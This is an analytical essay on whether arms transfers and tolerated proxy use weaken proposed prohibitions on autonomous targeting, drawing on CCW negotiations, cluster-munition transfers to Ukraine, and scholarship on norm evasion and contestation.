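# How proxies and arms transfers affect prohibitions on autonomous targeting

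## Autonomous targeting, the limits proposed for it, and how weapons pass to others

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Autonomous targeting is the selection and attack of a target that no person has chosen. Since 2013 governments have discussed whether to forbid or limit it, meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that its members extend by adding protocols on particular weapons. Many of these governments hold that a machine should not choose whom to kill without human control. But some of them arm other states or armed groups that may use weapons in that way, and some keep quiet when an ally does.

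No treaty prohibits autonomous targeting, though a ban has been proposed. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does apply to autonomous weapons, as members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) affirmed in 2019. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Most governments also say that people must keep control over the use of force. This is a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. A state that ships an autonomous weapon abroad today may go against this norm, but it breaks no ban unless the weapon or its likely use is unlawful on other grounds.

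### What the machine decides

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines these weapons in almost the same words. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a weapon with a simple sensor can meet it. The ICRC worries that AI makes a weapon's behaviour much harder to foresee.

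Weapons already differ widely in how much of an attack they automate. With terminal guidance, a drone pilot picks out a truck on a video feed and locks the drone's software onto it. The software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This is not autonomous targeting, because a person chose the truck.

A ship's close-in gun fires at approaching missiles faster than any crew could aim. Sailors switch it on, watch it and can stop it, but the machine selects each missile, so the gun meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. It has caused little alarm because it shoots at objects and stays where its operators can see it. However, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) records that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic treated such guns and armed sentry systems as forerunners of worse weapons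 when they called for a ban in 2012.

The dispute is mostly about machines that choose their own targets. For example, a drone might patrol an area for an hour with a stored profile of an artillery piece, or of a person carrying a rifle, and attack whatever matches. Whoever launched it knows what kind of target it will attack, but not which one, where, or when.

The line is harder to draw within a single drone. On the last day of the CCW's expert group, in September 2026, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put an understanding on record, according to the UN's automatic transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, they have made the choice. If they have given the machine only a category, and the machine decides which objects in that category to engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous. In den Bosch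 added that what matters is what a system can do. The group had considered tests based on the weapon's design purpose or main function but did not adopt them.

The capability test creates a problem for drone suppliers because it covers a drone that can search and strike alone, even if it normally flies to a target marked by its pilot, and regardless of how it is marketed. A drone that lacks this ability when it leaves the factory may gain it later through new software.

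Human control means a person's ability to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. How much control is enough remains in dispute. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control". The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures that would make this phrase more specific: limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks; a way to deactivate the weapon in time; and a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

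Turkey joined the consensus in September 2026 on the understanding that its language does not require constant direct human control in every phase and adds nothing to existing law. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that human control is important and that each state should decide its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. A supplier and its customer can therefore both claim human control when one means that a person approves each strike and the other means that an officer set the search area that morning.

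### The two-part proposal

Most proposals for new law would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit systems that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the situations, and the area, duration and scale of use. Such a treaty would allow a ship's missile-defence gun within those limits but ban a drone that hunts for people carrying rifles.

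The prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people rest on separate reasons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC consider a weapon unpredictable when its operator cannot predict the outcome of the use of force, because of either its design or something that happens during use. The objection to these weapons is practical and legal, since nobody can take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. The objection to weapons that target people is moral, and it would stand even if the machine were accurate. An ICRC expert told JURIST that they reduce human life to data and sensor operations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric drew on the moral argument in August 2026 when they warned of a red line in "the autonomous targeting of humans by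 machines", as quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

The ICRC supports its case for acting soon by citing the CCW protocol that prohibited blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, and it argues that states can do the same again. But the ICRC's own paper describes autonomous weapons as already in use and spreading fast, so states have lost part of the opportunity they had with blinding lasers.

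At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and claimed that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Neither side can cite a clean test of its claim, because wars with many new weapons also differ from other wars in many other ways.

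The expert group's draft of December 2025 is much narrower than the ICRC's proposal. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Nearly all of this restates existing law. The draft would forbid attacks on civilians, but it does not ban machines that target enemy soldiers. The closest provision is that states "should" restrict these weapons to military objects. So the part of the ICRC's proposal that most directly concerns machines choosing whom to kill had not gained agreement even as draft language.

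### From the first talks to the mandate of November 2026

Blanchard and Goussac trace the subject to a UN human rights expert's report in 2010 and a second, more urgent one in 2013. CCW members then held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and replaced them with the formal expert group. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The group began work on its draft in 2024. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

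The General Assembly votes by majority. In 2023, 164 states supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons, tabled by Austria, according to the ICRC. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for "an instrument" does not amount to a vote for a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which has an incentive to count generously, put the number of governments behind a binding text at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)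 describes that figure as covering states "supporting or open to" one.

Voluntary agreements have not done better with the big military powers. Summits on responsible military AI produced a declaration in The Hague in 2023, which China endorsed, and a blueprint in Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries signed, including the United States. At the 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the closing document. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused. Because the document was voluntary, a dislike of binding law cannot explain the refusals.

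The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria welcomed it but complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and a group of seven had asked for a draft in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a draft by 2028. The United States wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally.

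Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but his account is consistent with the outcome. "Protocol" became "framework protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then just "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still said states would negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

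Under the mandate that remained, the expert group will elaborate an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That choice will also require consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should settle "which weapons can be forbidden" and which states can only regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). His comment suggests that the two-part idea is still under consideration, though it is no longer in the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules.

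The states that arm Ukraine were on both sides of this argument. The United States openly opposed a binding mandate, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. Belgium was in the group that led the push for a protocol, and Norway had asked in New York for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. Ukraine was not among the five states that voted no in October, nor among those the diplomats named. Ukraine's largest suppliers have therefore mostly not backed a treaty. Belgium or Norway could be accused of hypocrisy for passing on an autonomous weapon, but a supplier that never backed a ban hardly could.

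### How weapons pass to others

A transfer is the passing of weapons, parts, software or the rights to them to another state or group. A proxy is an armed group or state that fights with a sponsor's support and partly for the sponsor's ends. A sponsor is a state that arms, funds, trains or directs a proxy. A government that buys missiles from a friendly state and fights its own war is a customer or an ally rather than a proxy, however much it depends on the seller.

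Russia calls Ukraine a proxy of the West. Ukraine and its supporters dispute this, and the definition of a proxy supports them, because Ukraine is fighting an invasion of its own territory to survive and would have that aim whoever supplied it. The discussion below treats Ukraine as a state receiving arms for its defence. The label matters because the more a supplier directs the war, the more responsibility it bears for how the weapons behave.

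The most visible routes are gifts and sales, which a government approves, often with conditions on how the recipient may use the weapons. In a retransfer, a state passes on weapons it received from someone else, usually with the original supplier's consent. Poland, for example, needed Germany's approval before it could give Ukraine its German-made Leopard 2 tanks in 2023. In transit, a state only lets weapons cross its territory or airspace. Parts are harder to track because the cameras, processors and motors in a drone are also used in civilian goods, and their makers may never learn who the final buyer was.

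Software and training data matter more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind. A software update sent over a network can enable a drone to search for and select targets. Training data are the labelled images from which a program learns to recognise a tank or a soldier, and a state that shares them helps the recipient build autonomous targeting without sending a weapon. Governments guard both software and training data closely. In September 2026 Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data sets. That condition would also make it hard for outsiders to check what a supplied weapon can do.

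In the last case, a state has influence over an ally or a group, perhaps because it supplies them with other things, and chooses not to object when they use autonomous weapons against people. Tolerated use is not a transfer, but it belongs with the other cases because it also lets a government keep its own forces within a rule while its partner does what the rule forbids.

Treaties on other weapons contain clauses on transfer, and the draft on autonomous weapons had one for a while. The December 2025 text required states to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. Even this clause would have missed several of the ways these weapons reach others. The draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination"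 of weapons and components, so a guidance program or a set of labelled images sent alone would not count as one.

The clause appears to have disappeared in September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), again an automatic transcript, records In den Bosch announcing that he had removed a paragraph which Austria described as covering "manufacturing and other issues". He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut. Armenia said it would have welcomed text on transfer and on the risk of diversion, meaning weapons reaching someone other than the intended recipient. In den Bosch left the matter for possible future negotiations, so the group that resumes work in 2027 starts without agreed language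 on supply. The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations like any other weapon.

Some scholars and campaigners think a prohibition on autonomous targeting cannot hold if states that support it arm others who do not observe it, or say nothing when an ally breaks it. They argue that a government that supplies or excuses such use shows everyone else how little it values the rule. Others answer that prohibitions regularly survive violations, as long as enough states keep treating them as violations. Sceptics of weapons bans argue that rules follow practice, and that no declaration will keep autonomous targeting forbidden once armies and their clients rely on it. Those who put self-defence first argue that a state under attack may use any lawful weapons that help it survive, and that friendly states may supply it with them.

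## The view that supplying others weakens a prohibition

Campaigners made this argument most fully after July 2023, when the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded. A 2008 treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, bans them, but neither country has joined it. Human Rights Watch, in *US Cluster Munition Transfers Raise Humanitarian Concerns* (2024), still called the transfers "contrary to the norms" of the treaty. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard, wrote in Just Security in 2023 that the decision would "break with a widely followed international norm" and encourage the weapons to spread. The charity Humanity & Inclusion, in *Civilians will bear the brunt of cluster munitions for decades to come*, called the ban a strong norm that the American transfer was weakening.

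None of these critics accused the United States of breaking the treaty. *Beyond Black and White*, an article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, treats the legal position as clear-cut and attributes the controversy to the social side of norms, which bind states through what others expect of them. Human Rights Watch raised a related worry about AI in war in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warning that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgment.

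### From one shipment to a weaker rule

Suppose a government requires its own soldiers to approve every drone strike on a person. It gives an ally at war, which has accepted no such limit, drones that can find and attack enemy soldiers unaided, and the ally uses them that way. The enemy loses troops, as the supplier wanted, and the supplier can truthfully tell its parliament that its own forces keep a person in charge of every strike. The supplier may have asked the ally for promises about use, but it has little influence over weapons once it has handed them over, as the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warned about the cluster munitions for Ukraine.

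Other governments draw conclusions from arms transfers. Stefan Bakumenko and John Ramming Chappell argue in The Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* (2025) that supplying arms without conditions can signal approval of how the recipient fights. They add that the supplier does further damage by insisting that the transfers are lawful, because this presents the recipient's conduct as normal.

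Supplying others also weakens criticism of violations, which is the main way states enforce a norm. Docherty calls such objections "critical" to keeping the norm against cluster munitions strong. When a supplier condemns the enemy's autonomous drones but says nothing about its ally's, the objection looks like a wartime tactic. Governments friendly to the supplier also have reason to stay quiet, and countries outside the war learn that a state with powerful friends can use the weapon without consequences.

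Countries that feel safe can easily keep observing the rule, but those that expect to fight will want the weapon and will have a precedent to cite. If enough of them follow that precedent, the rule will bind only states that had no use for the weapon.

Critics can point to actual shipments, and to governments that stayed silent about them, as evidence for the start of this chain. It is much harder to show that a government adopted a forbidden weapon because it saw another supply one, since a government that expects a war has its own reasons to want the weapon. The American transfer may also have exposed a norm that was already weaker than campaigners thought. Elvira Rosert, a scholar of international relations, held that the transfer violated a norm even if it was legal. A paper from the IFHV, a German institute for the law of armed conflict, reports her view but suggests a different explanation,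 a growing gap between attempts to extend the law of war and what the armed forces expected to apply it consider appropriate.

### Búzás's theory of evasion

In *Evading international law*, the political scientist Zoltán Búzás (2017) defines evasion as intentionally complying with the letter of a law but not its purpose, to reduce an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. He classifies states' responses to a treaty by whether they follow its letter and whether they serve its purpose, and illustrates the categories with the international convention on whaling.

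| Response | Keeps the letter | Serves the purpose | Example from whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep compliance | Yes | Yes | Australia and others respected quotas or stopped whaling |
| Deep violation | No | No | The Soviet Union disregarded quotas, size limits and closed seasons |
| Good-faith non-compliance | No | Yes | A storm cuts radio contact, so ships miss the news that the season has ended |
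| Evasion | Yes | No | Japan went on whaling under permits for scientific research |

Evasion is possible because no legal text matches its purpose exactly. Búzás (2018) similarly argues in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* that governments carry over only part of a social norm when they write it into a treaty, so some conduct stays legal even though it violates the norm.

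Japan's whaling shows why a government would choose this. In 1982 the whaling convention's non-whaling members had the votes to pass a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan had a long whaling tradition and a politically influential fishing industry, and it lodged a formal objection, which the convention allowed. It later dropped the objection under pressure from the United States, the moratorium's main champion. But the convention also lets members issue permits for "scientific research", and in 1987 Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic. That programme and its successor killed over 10,000 whales, and the successor produced two peer-reviewed papers. The head of Japan's fisheries agency said the programme was necessary for a stable supply of whale meat.

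Evasion gave something to both Washington, which open violation would have angered, and the whalers, whom full compliance would have angered. Búzás expects governments to evade when the alternatives are burdensome, ineffective or unavailable, provided that the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose is wide and they have the lawyers to find it. His cases suggest that evaders tend to be democracies with at least a superficial respect for the rule of law. Many of the states that export arms and also support bans fit this description.

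Researchers who study compliance generally compare a state's conduct with the text of the treaty, so they miss evasion and would have counted Japan as compliant. Búzás calls evasion a false positive because it can make a treaty look successful while doing the same harm as a violation. Stricter monitoring helps little when there is no breach to find. He recommends writing the purpose into the treaty, adding broad clauses against evasion, and letting courts interpret the text.

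In 2014 the International Court of Justice interpreted the whaling convention's research exemption in light of the convention's purpose and ordered Japan to stop its research whaling programme. Japan proposed a new one that year, then excluded whaling disputes from the court's jurisdiction in 2015. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling openly.

### What carries over to weapons

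A government that supplies arms often faces opposing pressures like Japan's. An ally asks for weapons, while treaty partners and campaigners at home ask for restraint. By supplying the weapon but not using it, the government can satisfy the ally and keep its own record clean. The same measurement problem arises, because a count of what members do with their own forces leaves out what they make possible for others. Some treaties already contain the kind of clause Búzás recommends, an assistance clause that forbids parties to help anyone do what the treaty bans. Human Rights Watch says the one in the cluster munitions treaty has affected even non-members such as the United States.

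*Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, applies the idea of evasion to hostile acts short of war. States can use proxies, sabotage or cyberattacks to undermine another country without using the armed force that would legally count as aggression. The article also describes how a state can use one accepted principle to shield the violation of another. An arms supplier can use self-defence this way by answering every question about a weapon with the recipient's right to defend itself, though the supplier may also sincerely believe that justification.

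That possibility is a problem for the whole comparison. Búzás infers an intent to evade from behaviour that makes little sense except as a way around a rule, such as killing thousands of whales to produce two papers. Sending drones to an ally under attack makes sense whether or not a rule exists. Japan also killed the whales with its own ships, whereas an arms supplier lets another government, with its own aims, decide how to use the weapons.

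The American transfers do not fit the theory well either. The United States had not joined the cluster munitions treaty, so it had no treaty obligation to evade. Its own export rule barred cluster munitions that leave more than one percent of their bomblets unexploded, and the campaign group Human Rights Now (2023) said that by bypassing this rule the country was "eroding its own standard of protection". But American law lets the president waive the rule, and Búzás does not count the valid use of an exception as evasion unless the exception is so loose that nobody can tell valid use from abuse. His theory fits better where a treaty member quietly helps with a non-member's shipment.

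Autonomous targeting raises a more basic difficulty, because there is not yet a treaty whose terms a state could comply with. In September 2026 Docherty was still urging the expert group in Geneva to adopt its draft text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) records her saying that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this could wait for negotiations. A state can therefore export a drone built to hunt soldiers without needing a loophole. Only the 2018 version of the theory applies, in which lawful conduct violates a norm, and governments still disagree about how much human control this norm requires.

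Supply is also harder to detect. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that autonomous weapons develop from civilian AI, so their spread is impossible to monitor. This claim is too strong for complete drones, which inspectors can recover from a battlefield, but it is nearly true of software. A transfer that nobody notices cannot discourage anyone from following the rule, though it still puts the weapon into use.

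### The charge of hypocrisy

A government that arms the users of a weapon also loses standing to condemn its use. Even when its criticism is accurate, the accused can answer by citing the critic's own conduct, which shifts the discussion from the harm to the critic.

The United States has been open to this criticism more than once. The United States Institute of Peace pointed out that in July 2023 the country destroyed the last of its chemical weapons a day after deciding to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Later Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, condemned Iran's use of cluster munitions against Israel as "inherently indiscriminate". Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* contrasts his remark with a September 2025 Pentagon contract, worth up to $829.1 million, to buy new cluster shells from a company owned by the Israeli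 government. Although the contract was for America's own arsenal rather than for supply to others, it exposed the United States to the same criticism, which Iran can also make.

How much the loss of standing matters depends on who is condemning the violation. The foreign minister of Laos also objected to the American transfers, and nobody could easily call him a hypocrite, since his country is still clearing bombs that the United States dropped decades ago. On autonomous weapons, a charge of hypocrisy would hurt Belgium or Norway more than the larger suppliers that never backed a ban, and a future treaty needs governments like these two as advocates. But a hypocritical government still concedes that the rule exists, which matters to people who think prohibitions survive violations.

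### What the view predicts

Docherty counted more than 15 countries that spoke out against the use of cluster munitions after the American announcement of July 2023. If supplying others weakens a prohibition, later shipments should draw fewer protests, from fewer kinds of country.

If this view is right, suppliers should also stop explaining themselves. In 2023, however, American officials justified sending cluster munitions to Ukraine by citing a shortage of ordinary shells, low failure rates in tests, and written assurances from Ukraine. Sophie Duroy, a law scholar at the University of Essex, argues in *When intelligence accountability backfires* (2026) that a state's silence about its legal reasons makes a rule look optional when other states do not object. She discusses the American strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022. President Biden offered no legal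 justification, and other governments, apart from the Taliban, praised the killing or said nothing. Duroy limits her findings to intelligence work.

However, Duroy also thinks that contested legal justifications do harm, because they blur what a rule forbids, and Bakumenko and Chappell likewise treat a supplier's claims of legality as harmful. If both silence and argument weaken a norm, neither can count as evidence against the view. A narrower and more useful prediction is that suppliers that once felt obliged to justify themselves will gradually stop doing so.

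If the view is right, new suppliers should also appear, including some treaty members. As of July 2023, no member of the treaty banning cluster munitions had sent them to Ukraine, though many had sent other arms, so a first shipment of cluster munitions by a member would be strong evidence for the view.

If this view is right, we would also expect states to withdraw from treaties, and some have begun to. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called the 2025 withdrawals from the cluster munitions and landmine treaties unprecedented. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and in April it joined Poland, Latvia and Estonia in announcing plans to leave the landmine treaty. All four border Russia, so fear of invasion explains their decisions at least as well as arms transfers do.

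Finally, if this view is right, more states should vote against the rule. UN votes on autonomous weapons show no such trend so far, since support was almost the same in October 2026 as in 2023. But the resolutions contained different requests, and a government can vote yes without restricting whom it arms.

### Whether formal compliance still limits weapons

The main reply is that formal compliance can do a great deal of good even when it is incomplete. A government that keeps a rule only to protect its reputation still does not use the weapon itself. Human Rights Watch, while criticising the American transfers, reported that Bulgaria, Slovakia and South Africa had finished destroying their cluster munitions and that Peru, the last treaty member with a stockpile, did so in December 2023. The United States stayed outside the treaty, but between its 2003 invasion of Iraq and the report it used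 cluster munitions only once, in Yemen in 2009. Even a state that evades a rule can still show some restraint. Búzás thinks Japan would probably have killed more whales without its critics.

Supporters of the supply view can answer that these states gave up a weapon they did not expect to need, and some evidence supports them. Docherty reports that after the 2003 invasion, the American Third Infantry Division called the bomblets "losers" in its lessons-learned review and asked whether they were a Cold War relic. The treaty did not yet exist, so at least part of the later restraint had military causes. Until a government feels threatened, observers cannot tell whether it is restraining itself or simply has no use for the weapon. The behaviour of treaty members near a war is therefore better evidence than the number of shells destroyed in peacetime.

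The reply is even weaker for autonomous targeting, because there may be no separate stockpile to destroy. A government could promise to keep a person in control of its own drones, send an ally the same model with the search function switched on, and later switch on that function for its own forces with a software update.

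## The view that prohibitions survive violation by others

A norm sets out how states ought to behave, so a state that behaves otherwise breaks the norm without disproving it. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) writes that norms can stay valid when someone violates them, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Richard Price, a political scientist known for his book on the taboo against chemical weapons, credits the idea to a 1986 article by Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie.

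Suppose again that an ally uses supplied drones to hunt soldiers autonomously. If it denies doing so, or says that only a desperate emergency could excuse it, it admits that there is a rule. The supplier admits the same when it explains the shipment to its parliament, and so does every government that complains. The dispute may also push governments to say exactly what the rule requires, which they had previously avoided. On this view, the episode could strengthen the rule.

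Percy and Sandholtz (2022) defend the strongest version of this view in *Why norms rarely die*. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring states to declare war. In their account, states had modified or replaced these norms, or the norms had become obsolete. They argue that norms withstand even high levels of non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of rules. Even *How Norms Die*, an article on torture and assassination in American policy, allows that a norm can lie dormant and revive. But Percy and Sandholtz define death as ceasing "to exist in any form", and very few norms die by that definition. A prohibition could count as surviving even after states had rewritten it to permit most of what it once forbade.

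### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Some disputes about a rule harm it more than others. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013) distinguishes two kinds. In a dispute over application, the parties accept a rule but disagree about whether it covers a given case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, someone denies that the rule is right.

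Disputes over how a rule applies are normal, since no drafter can foresee every case, and settling them makes the rule more precise. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give the example of the responsibility to protect, a principle that a UN summit adopted in 2005. Under it, other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, France's foreign minister invoked the principle. Other governments rejected his reading, and the dispute made clear that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters.

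By contrast, once enough governments doubt that a rule is right, more of them break it and fewer object. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also attach conditions to the hopeful half of their argument. Most states must still comply, because constant violation destroys the trust a rule depends on. Disputes about how the rule applies must also be settled eventually, since nobody can condemn a breach of a rule whose meaning is always open.

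A dispute over how a rule applies can turn into a dispute over whether the rule is justified, as happened with whaling. Búzás treated Japan's research whaling as evasion. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann class it as a dispute over application, because Japan argued at length that it was keeping the rules. The two readings are compatible, since Búzás asks whether the whales were any safer and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann ask whether the rule still had authority. During the 1990s, whaling countries began to point out that some species were no longer endangered, and several Caribbean and African states objected to Western environmentalists deciding what other people eat. In 2006 the whaling side passed a resolution against the moratorium, though it lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. Catches still stayed small, with Norway and Iceland taking 516 minke whales between them in 2012. The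 moratorium lost authority without a dramatic rise in violations, so counting violations would not have shown the change.

### Six norms under challenge

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the distinction on six norms. The four contemporary norms are the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium, and the duty to prosecute grave international crimes, which underlies the International Criminal Court (ICC). The two historical cases are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to raid enemy trade. They coded challengers' arguments from newspaper reports, diplomatic records and debates in international organisations. Norms tended to weaken when challengers denied the core claim, but they held when challengers disputed only application and the dispute did not become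 permanent.

Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) explain in *Contestation from within* how the coding worked for torture and the ICC. The last row of the table extends that coding to human control.

| Norm | Dispute over application | Dispute over validity |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on torture | A state says its methods do not amount to torture | A state claims an exception for war or emergency |
| Duty to prosecute grave crimes | A state says the court is biased or has misjudged a case | A state puts peace or sovereignty first, or calls the court colonial |
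| Human control over weapons | A state says an officer who sets the search area is in control | A state says machines may select human targets without human control |

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that challengers in the contemporary cases shifted to disputing validity depending on whether they thought international institutions treated them fairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

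The ICC is their clearest example of a dispute that hardened. In 2008 its prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case, as the court's statute allows, but the Council only took note of the request. African states then proposed letting the General Assembly grant such requests, but did not get a majority. Some governments began to say that the court existed to hunt Africans. The African Union called on its members to withdraw, and Burundi left in 2017. Al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment, and few African governments complained that nobody arrested him.

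The American challenge to the torture ban, by contrast, had almost vanished by 2008. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos that narrowed the definition of torture and placed some prisoners and territories outside the ban. America's allies never supported this position and criticised it both publicly and privately. In 2006 an American delegation defended the policy before the UN Committee against Torture, which reviews every treaty member in the same way. The committee rejected the American reading, but the United States kept taking part in the reviews. Lesch and colleagues attribute the challenge's decline partly to the committee and partly to American officials' growing doubts about whether the methods worked.

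This is good evidence that a norm can outlast a breach by a powerful state when friendly states object. It is weaker evidence about fair procedure, because Lesch and colleagues present their comparison as an illustration that needs further testing, and the two cases differ in other ways. The ICC could send a president to prison, while the torture committee could only issue recommendations. None of the six norms concerns weapons or supplying them to others.

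Lesch and colleagues code complaints about double standards as disputes over application, because the complaint is that states are not applying the rule evenly. By that coding, a government that accuses a supplier of condemning one side's autonomous drones while shipping them to the other is not yet attacking the rule. But the African challenge to the ICC also drew on complaints of unequal treatment, and it hardened when the institutions did not respond. Hypocrisy by suppliers is probably most dangerous where no institution can give the complaint a fair hearing, and none hears complaints about autonomous targeting.

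### Reactions as the test

Price takes violations more seriously than his argument first suggests. He wrote for the American Legion (2013) that someone must uphold a norm after a breach, or breaches become routine. In Good Authority (2017) he went further, writing that norms depend on punishing violators. *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price 2019) looks at the nature of the violations, the reactions of third parties, agreement in belief and practice, and how far institutions carry out the rule. Price had earlier contrasted the outcry over Syria's gas attacks with the muted response to Iraq's in the 1980s.

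He also watches for imitators. In 2013 he saw no "stampede of would-be violators" after Syria. He worried more about American torture, because many governments might imitate it. Lesch and colleagues later found few imitators, so even an expert may misjudge a norm's prospects while the dispute is recent.

This test is harder to meet when governments arm their allies, because the governments with the most influence over a client also have the most reason to keep quiet about what it does. If they do, both Price's and Docherty's arguments imply that the prohibition will erode. The two views differ only about the effect of shipments that draw loud objections.

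Loud objections may also make belief in a rule look stronger than it is. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, a study of the general public, argues that some citizens privately support taboo policies but hide that support for fear of disapproval. Governments may behave differently, but if some condemn autonomous targeting only because others do, their support for a prohibition could disappear quickly once condemnation becomes awkward.

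### Rosert's forecast

Elvira Rosert applied this reasoning to an actual transfer in July 2023, days after the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. She told Völkerrechtsblog that she saw no relevant actor questioning the ban's validity or the reasons for it. Both governments were justifying themselves carefully, and President Biden had called the decision difficult, which she took as evidence that the norm influenced even a country that had not joined the ban. She expected that treating the weapons as a last resort for a country fighting for its existence would strengthen the stigma, but she called this an "educated guess" and admitted that wishful thinking might have guided her.

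If she was right, we should expect suppliers and users to keep giving reasons and accepting conditions, countries that are not fighting for survival to avoid cluster munitions, and shipments to end when the emergency does. We should also expect no government to start saying that the ban was a mistake. The forecast fails if states come to buy and ship cluster munitions without comment. Lithuania left the treaty while at peace, which is already evidence against part of the forecast.

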